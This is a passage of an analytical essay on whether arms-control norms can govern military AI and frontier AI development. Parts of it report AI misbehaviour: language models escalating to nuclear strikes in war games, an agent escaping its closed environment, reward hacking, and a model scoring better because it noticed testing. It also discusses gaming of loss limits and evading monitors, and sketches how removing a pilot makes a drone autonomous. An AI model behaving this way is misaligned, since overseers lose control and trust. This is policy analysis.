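The three Western governments' votes look odd because they had promised much the same thing three years earlier. They may have objected less to human control than to a text that endorses abolition and in which states without nuclear weapons set terms for those that have them. The American and Russian votes also fit a wider pattern. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes both countries opposing more than one text on military AI. Other governments will find it harder to hold the nuclear powers to a rule that those powers declined to support, even though the votes don't amount to a claim that machines should make the decision.

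Most nuclear powers would gain little from letting a machine decide whether to launch. The usual reason to automate a launch is fear that a surprise attack would kill the leaders before they could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to address this fear. If sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the leadership had fallen silent, authority to launch passed to officers in a bunker. The journalist David Hoffman reported that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but kept the officers. Submarines that can survive an attack, and commanders with authority delegated in advance, also let a country retaliate while keeping people in charge. A country with few missiles and vulnerable leaders has weaker alternatives to automation and would gain more from it.

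*AI Arms and Influence* cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may also make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. This advantage depends on the enemy knowing about the system, so a state that wanted it would have to reveal that it had broken the norm of human control. A state that automated for speed, or to survive a first strike, could keep the system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

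The main weakness of the launch norm is that a breach would be hard to see. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, but only a few officers and engineers would know how a command system works. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that limits on AI in nuclear command would be visible to an adversary at all. Rivals might learn of a breach only through a spy or defector, or after a launch.

### Warning, planning and advice

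A president can make the final decision to launch and still depend on machines for nearly all information about an attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. Petrov had no authority to launch, so a rule that covered only the launch decision would not have required a human in his role.

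It is hard to say which uses of AI in warning and planning should count as a breach of the norm of human control. Computers have sorted warning data for decades, and better software might catch more false alarms or give leaders more time. It might also give only a single recommendation, with no way to question it, to a president who has minutes to decide. At some point, software that informs the decision is in effect making it, but nobody outside the room could say when. More people could also breach the norm, because a staff officer might consult a language model without asking anyone senior.

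### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

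Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action had changed knew it was an accident.

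Tactical nuclear strikes occurred in 95 percent of games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser nuclear moves by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Threats usually failed, with opponents backing down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

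GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look far more restrained than it was. However, only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other differences between the scenarios.

All three models treated nuclear weapons as different in kind from conventional ones, but usually used them anyway. They mostly kept to a higher limit, between tactical strikes and all-out nuclear war. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrains people, or may have learned from Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable. The human taboo against using nuclear weapons may also be weaker than it looks, and may have held only because no great-power crisis has yet pushed leaders far enough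 to break it.

The games cannot settle that, because no humans played the same scenarios. Some scenarios also included wording that pushed players to act, such as telling one side that "this opportunity may not come again". Newer models have replaced all three and might play differently. Payne does cite a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an American–Chinese crisis. The models were also very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

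Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His war games are more relevant to the use of models as advisers. An official who asks a model for options might receive a list that makes a limited nuclear strike look routine. Biden and Xi's statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons would not forbid that.

### What human control of a weapon requires

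Since 2013, campaigners against autonomous weapons have called for "meaningful human control". They usually mean that the person using a weapon understands how it will behave, knows what is in the area, limits where and for how long it operates, and is accountable for the result. Governments have never agreed on how well the person must understand the weapon or how large the area can be.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use, but some supervised defensive weapons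 are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

Those exemptions protect weapons that armed forces already rely on. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor might react too slowly. A complete ban on autonomous weapons would therefore be clear, but it would require armed forces to give up defenses they rely on. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed narrower rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects nobody can predict, and restrict the rest. The proposed ban on weapons that target people resembles the mine ban, since a landmine also harms whoever sets it off without anyone deciding to attack that person.

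### The same drone with different software

The war in Ukraine has made autonomy much more valuable. Most small attack drones need a radio link to a pilot, and both armies jam those links. Manufacturers have answered with software that takes over for the last part of the flight. In a simplified version, it works like this:

1. A camera sends images to a small computer on the drone.
2. A detection program marks objects that resemble a tank, a truck or a person, and gives each a score for how good the match is.
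3. The pilot selects one of these objects and approves the attack.
4. A tracking program keeps the object in view and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails.

An engineer could remove the pilot by changing the third step so that the program attacks whichever object has the highest score. The camera, the airframe and the explosive would stay the same. The result might be a bad weapon, because the program could mistake a tractor for a tank, but the change is small and quick to reverse.

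A witness who sees a drone dive at a truck cannot tell whether a person approved the attack. The radio link is not a reliable clue, because a pilot may have approved the target before jamming cut the link, and an active link does not prove that the pilot approved anything. The wreck may not preserve the software. After fighting in Libya in 2020, a UN panel described Turkish Kargu-2 drones as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The manufacturer said the drone could not attack without an operator's command, and the public evidence does not establish how the fighters had used it.

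Armies can partly substitute fibre-optic control for autonomy. Some drones in Ukraine unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which jammers can't affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Each drone also still needs a pilot, so the fibre is little help to an army that wants to send hundreds at once.

### How the AI norms rate

These ratings use the same scale as those for the older norms.

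| Norm | Bright line | Visibility | Military value | Substitute | Hands | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides on nuclear use | Yes | Low | Low? | Yes | Few | Some? |
| Limits on AI in nuclear warning, planning and advice | No | Low | Medium? | Partly | Some | Weak? |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | No | Low | High? | Partly | Many | Weak |

The norm of human control over nuclear launch looks much like the norm against using nuclear weapons, except that a breach could stay hidden. That may matter less here than elsewhere, because a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine risks accidental war even if no one finds out.

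Limits on autonomous weapons are vague, and the expected gain from breaking them is high, as was true of the limits on city bombing and torture. Fear of retaliation in kind is unlikely to help, since Russia and Ukraine each already expect the other to automate whatever it can. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be clearer, but violations would be just as hard to detect, because a drone that can recognise a truck needs only different software to recognise a soldier.

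### The review conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also covers blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. New rules have wide support, with 163 states backing a General Assembly resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Before the November conference, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. Midway through the conference week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

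Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced how the proposal shrank:

- At the start, it was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law, with new rules "where appropriate".
- That night, supporters offered an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
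- At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
- By half past three both had gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The new mandate keeps the subject under discussion until 2028 but leaves Russia and the United States with a veto over any binding result.

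Løvold concludes that supporters will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere, as the campaign against landmines did. They could probably get clearer wording that way. But Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who warns that a ban is hard to call successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. The mine ban influenced states outside it, but mostly while they had little use for mines. Autonomous drones are becoming more useful, although activists told ABC News that armed forces had so far used drones that strike independently in only a few instances.

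### A supplier's limits and the war with Iran

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a contract dispute that involved a limit on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use AI companies' models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose model Claude already ran on classified military networks, refused to drop two restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, which left open whether later ones might be.

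The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use AI for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide what the military may lawfully do. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March and won a temporary order from a federal judge in California, but the litigation continued. OpenAI had meanwhile announced its own agreement for classified networks and said the agreement also required human responsibility for the use of force.

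Both sides said they accepted the limit, so their dispute was mainly over who had the authority to set and interpret it. Anthropic's refusal could not stop the Pentagon from building a weapon with someone else's model, but it brought the question to public attention, which a secret change to a drone's software would not have done.

The war with Iran began the next day. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds. People may have had longer than that to check each target, because many could work at once and planners had probably prepared some of the list in advance.

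One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir denied there was any evidence against its software. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that in June Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

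If Amodei's description is right, Maven was not an autonomous weapon as the Pentagon defines one, because a person approved each attack. A rule requiring only human approval would permit a strike even if the officer accepted a wrong target after a glance at the screen. That strike might violate a requirement for meaningful control, but investigators would need to know what the officer saw, how much time the officer had, and whether anyone could have said no.

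## Limits on building more powerful AI

Some proposals would stop developers from building AI systems above a certain level of ability, whatever the systems are used for, or make developers wait until they can control them. A few companies have voluntarily paused work, but no shared limit is in force. The hardest part is deciding where to set the limit, because AI becomes more capable by degrees and nobody has found an event in its development as distinct as a nuclear explosion.

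### Red lines and bans

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including several Nobel laureates. The call left the final list to governments but offered examples. Some concern how AI is used, such as giving it control of nuclear weapons, while others concern what developers build, such as systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human permission, or that people cannot shut down. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not agreed on any such list.

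In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not become law. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development.

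A rule of "no superintelligence" is less clear than "no gas", although it sounds as absolute, because "superintelligence" is as open to argument as "severe" in the torture convention. Models already beat people at some tasks and fail at others, so a developer could deny for a long time that its system was superintelligent. A rule based on a list of precursors would cover such a system earlier, but it could also cover systems that people already use, which is the complaint in Reason's headline.

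In November Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The ban would apply to a method of development rather than a level of ability, but self-improvement is also a matter of degree. Developers already use AI for a growing part of their research, and its share could rise from half to nearly all without a clear point at which AI began to build its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

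The Trump administration has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six AI companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises about internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. These promises cover how companies supervise their work but do not limit how capable their models may become.

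### Company promises and pauses

The companies' own safety frameworks came closer to a limit on development, but several of the promises have since become weaker:

- In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train models above certain danger levels until it had suitable safeguards.
- In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.
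- In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise. Its new policy foresaw a delay mainly if the company was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant.

Both companies feared that a cautious developer would fall behind less cautious ones. The conditions on their promises resemble the reservations that Britain and France attached to the Geneva Protocol, which released them from the ban on gas if an enemy used it first. The ban survived these reservations, partly because each side knew the other's gas would hurt it badly. A company that breaks its promise on AI has less to fear from a rival doing the same, because the rival is usually already building as fast as it can.

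Even so, two companies have recently held back at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its closed environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into security and safety research.

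These pauses are better evidence of restraint than any published framework, because they delayed work the companies wanted to do. But each company chose when to stop and could start again whenever it liked. Anthropic also had an unreleased model already stronger than anything it sold.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that the leading developers agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limit could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their main reason, that even a well-intentioned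 AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

A threshold needs a unit, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. In the second, much of which uses reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving as they want. Perplexity measures the result of the first stage. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next in a text, then

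perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a text has three words, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the loss. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured its models on its own computer code, which they had not seen in training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the results, and 机器之心 gives more exact figures for the newest models. If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens, the words and fragments of words that models process, the figures translate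 as follows:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |
| Range where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

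Small differences in a model's loss can correspond to very large differences in what it can do. OpenAI reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A limit would have to specify the loss to about a hundredth, and developers would all have to measure it the same way.

Perplexity is a useful yardstick because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and models do not reach its maximum score as they do on ordinary tests. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may bring dangers of its own. Falling perplexity can be a sign that new abilities are coming before anyone has thought to test for them, but developers cannot tell from it which abilities to expect. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody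 had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

Anyone setting the first threshold would also have to work quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-6.2 Astra's score to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one. Negotiators usually need longer than five months to agree on the text of a treaty.

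As Constantin notes, OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. OpenAI also expects to relax the limit, so developers would argue again at every threshold. But a developer may find it easier to accept a delay than to give something up permanently.

### What a limit on loss would miss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the losses of his own company's models and explaining why he would not base a limit on them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

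Loss does not register what a model learns through reinforcement learning. 机器之心 sets out Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

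Developers could also make a model's loss look worse than it is. They could change how training winds down, add other goals to the training, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. These changes need not harm the finished product, and customers do not pay for low pretraining loss. Making a model look weaker on a broad capability score is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about it. Once a number becomes a limit, companies' ordinary commercial choices will tend to drift towards whatever keeps their models within it. Kaplan does not assume that companies would cheat deliberately. Russia got around the INF Treaty more deliberately, by dividing the tests of its 9M729 missile into two sets that each looked permissible.

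Supporters of a limit on pretraining should worry most that it could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means. He cites automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better, on four Claude models that had similar later training. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and scores fell with each larger model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have scored better only because it behaved better during tests.

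In the older cases, norms tended to last when states had a permitted substitute. Lasers that dazzle soldiers, for example, serve some of the same purposes as blinding lasers without blinding anyone. But if reinforcement learning produces the same dangerous abilities as pretraining, a limit on loss could be easy to keep because it would no longer prevent them.

OpenAI reasonably answers that better pretrained models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. It has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat harder to read. Kaplan concedes the danger but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. Kaplan and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in their arguments, and Kaplan's company tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one.

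The two proposals are more similar than this dispute suggests. Pachocki wanted limits based on loss together with other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. He also supports a pause of some days between training a new model and using it to develop AI. Limits based on several measures would be much harder to game than a limit based on a single number. They would also give developers more to dispute, because someone would have to decide how to weigh a bad result on one measure against a good result on another.

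### A line drawn in computing power

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models subject their developers to special safety duties. Neither law forbids training above that threshold. A treaty could make the same number a cap, which would have the form of a bright line.

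The threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses some of the models it was meant to cover. Kaplan reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with less computation than that, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that, because of the threshold, regulation did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the request more credible.

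The company has not said which models fell below the threshold. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another user of the forum LessWrong pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more.

A lower threshold would help for a while. Epoch AI's *a rosetta stone for ai benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same level of capability. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about fifteen months of progress. The table starts with a model that needs 10²⁶ operations and assumes chips like those that Nvidia sold in 2023, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

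| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed to train it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | About 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | About 17,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 2,800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 460 |

Epoch AI's rate is an average over several years, and the future rate could be higher or lower. If it roughly holds, every developer could obey a fixed compute cap while the models it permits become steadily more powerful. States weakened the submarine rule by adding exceptions, but a compute cap can become ineffective even if no one changes or breaks it.

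Limiting a company's total computing power might work better than limiting a single training run. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict how much compute companies spend on making AI more capable. They point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does and would be very hard to evade. Schelling would probably have preferred that definition, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a more complicated one, so that companies could still use the rest of their chips for safety research and serving customers.

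### What outsiders can see

The network that monitors the nuclear test ban can detect an explosion above about 500 tons of TNT without the tester's help, but no instrument can measure a model's loss from outside the building. Checking whether developers are keeping to a limit on AI therefore depends on what they choose to reveal or on people they let in.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company within agreed limits: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

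The first results show how much evidence confidentiality can keep from readers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Even with full access, METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what much of the evidence meant.

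The assessors can tell the public that something looks wrong, but outsiders often can't check their reasons. The companies let the assessors in voluntarily and could presumably stop. INF Treaty inspectors worked for the rival government, which made their inspections much more convincing.

A foreign government would learn still less. It could watch data centres by satellite, estimate their electricity use, follow chip sales and test any model on the market. From this it might estimate a country's total computing power fairly well. But it could not see what the chips were doing, and the models on the market lag behind those a laboratory has internally. Anthropic's internal model of August 2026 had a loss of 0.238. Its strongest public model in early December, Fable 5.2, had almost the same loss, 0.237, but by then Anthropic had an internal model at 0.225. To learn about such a model in time,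 a government would need spies or an agreement that let its own inspectors in.

### What a developer or state would gain

Of the many uses of better AI, AI research makes limits hardest to keep. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models on a newer set of tasks, mostly in software. If such models speed up research, a developer that breaks a limit gets both a stronger model and a faster way to build the next one. Secretly making mustard gas did not give a country this second advantage, because it did not steadily improve the country's ability to do chemistry.

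The size of this advantage is uncertain. According to 机器之心, Cotra and Denain also found that OpenAI's loss had fallen faster without an equally fast rise in capability scores. Experiments still need chips, so a developer with better models but little computing power might not get far ahead. But leaders act on what they expect, and OpenAI has written that "a similar avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

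The advantage in cyber operations is easier to demonstrate. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the companies' unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods, but they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. A government can use such knowledge to protect its own networks or to read other people's messages. If it expects a rival to find the next weakness, it has a strong reason to keep looking.

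Armies already use AI in planning, as American forces did with Maven in Iran. They may not need the newest models for this, so a limit on building more powerful ones might do little to hinder their planning.

### From a few laboratories to many

Other developers quickly catch up with the handful of companies that can build the most capable models, so a limit is harder to manage than that small number suggests. Sebastian Raschka compared test scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) and found that the best model anyone can download, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

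Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them. People can copy the model, train it further and remove its safeguards. Nuclear weapons have spread to only nine states in eighty years, so the number of holders has changed little while the norm against using them has existed. By contrast, AI of a given capability could spread from a few companies to thousands of users within a year.

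Raschka's three-month figure may understate the closed laboratories' lead, since their unreleased models are stronger than their public ones and models with similar test scores are not always equally useful. But it gives a rough idea of how long the leaders could pause alone before others caught up. Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than that, but a year's pause would outlast the lead unless Chinese developers also stopped or depended so much on American models that they slowed down too.

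### How the limits rate

These ratings use the same scale as those for the older norms, except that value of violation now includes commercial gain and "few" hands includes the heads of a few companies as well as national leaders. The White House accord is not rated because it sets no ceiling, and the Global Call is represented by one of its examples.

| Limit | Bright line | Visibility | Value of violation | Substitute | Hands | Retaliation |
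|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | No | Low | High? | Partly | Few | Weak? |
| No AI that builds better AI | No | Low | High | Partly | Some | Weak |
| No AI that can copy itself without permission | Partly | Low | Low? | Yes | Many | Weak |
| Company promises to wait for safeguards | No | Low | High? | Partly | Few | Weak |
| A limit on pretraining loss | Yes | Low | Medium? | Yes | Few | Weak |
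| A cap on compute per training run | Yes | Low | Medium? | Yes | Few? | Weak |

The broad bans look like the limits on city bombing and torture, because their key term is vague and breaking them promises a large gain. The two numerical limits look more like the INF Treaty, which set a clear number, banned weapons that had good substitutes, and had to restrain only two governments. That treaty lasted about thirty years, but it began with inspections of a kind that no AI laboratory has yet accepted from a foreign government.

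A ban on self-copying AI would require governments and companies to give up much less than limits on building more powerful AI would. Few of them want a system that spreads through computer networks without permission, because even its owner could lose control of it. The ban might therefore last, at least among large states, though criminals might still break it with a downloaded model.

Fear of retaliation is weak mainly because developers are already racing. If a limit took hold and most developers kept to it, each would have more to lose from a breach, because the others would start racing again. The rating reflects current conditions, in which no developer is holding back enough that its return to racing would deter a rival.

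### Grounds for optimism

Controlling computing hardware is a practical way to limit AI development. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments that controlled the supply of these chips and machines could restrict a country's total computing power, even if they could not see which models it trained. No comparable bottleneck existed for landmines or submarines. These controls would help most in the next few years, before more efficient training methods let small groups of chips do what now takes large ones.

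The people who would have to keep the limits also say they fear what would happen without them. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If leaders really believe they could lose control of an AI system, they have less to gain from building it, even in secret. Leaders who let a machine launch nuclear weapons take the same kind of risk. But fear may restrain AI developers only when they are close to the dangerous step, because each earlier step still brings money, discoveries and military power.

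States can also establish a norm without perfect verification. The Geneva Protocol never had inspectors. The five main nuclear powers had stopped testing by 1996, before the test-ban organisation built its current monitoring network, although seismologists could already detect large explosions.

AI developers have started to give each other better information without a treaty. OpenAI published its models' losses, which Pachocki acknowledged would show competitors where the company stood. Kaplan responded twelve days later by publishing Anthropic's. The two companies measured their losses on different text, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Google has not yet published its own.
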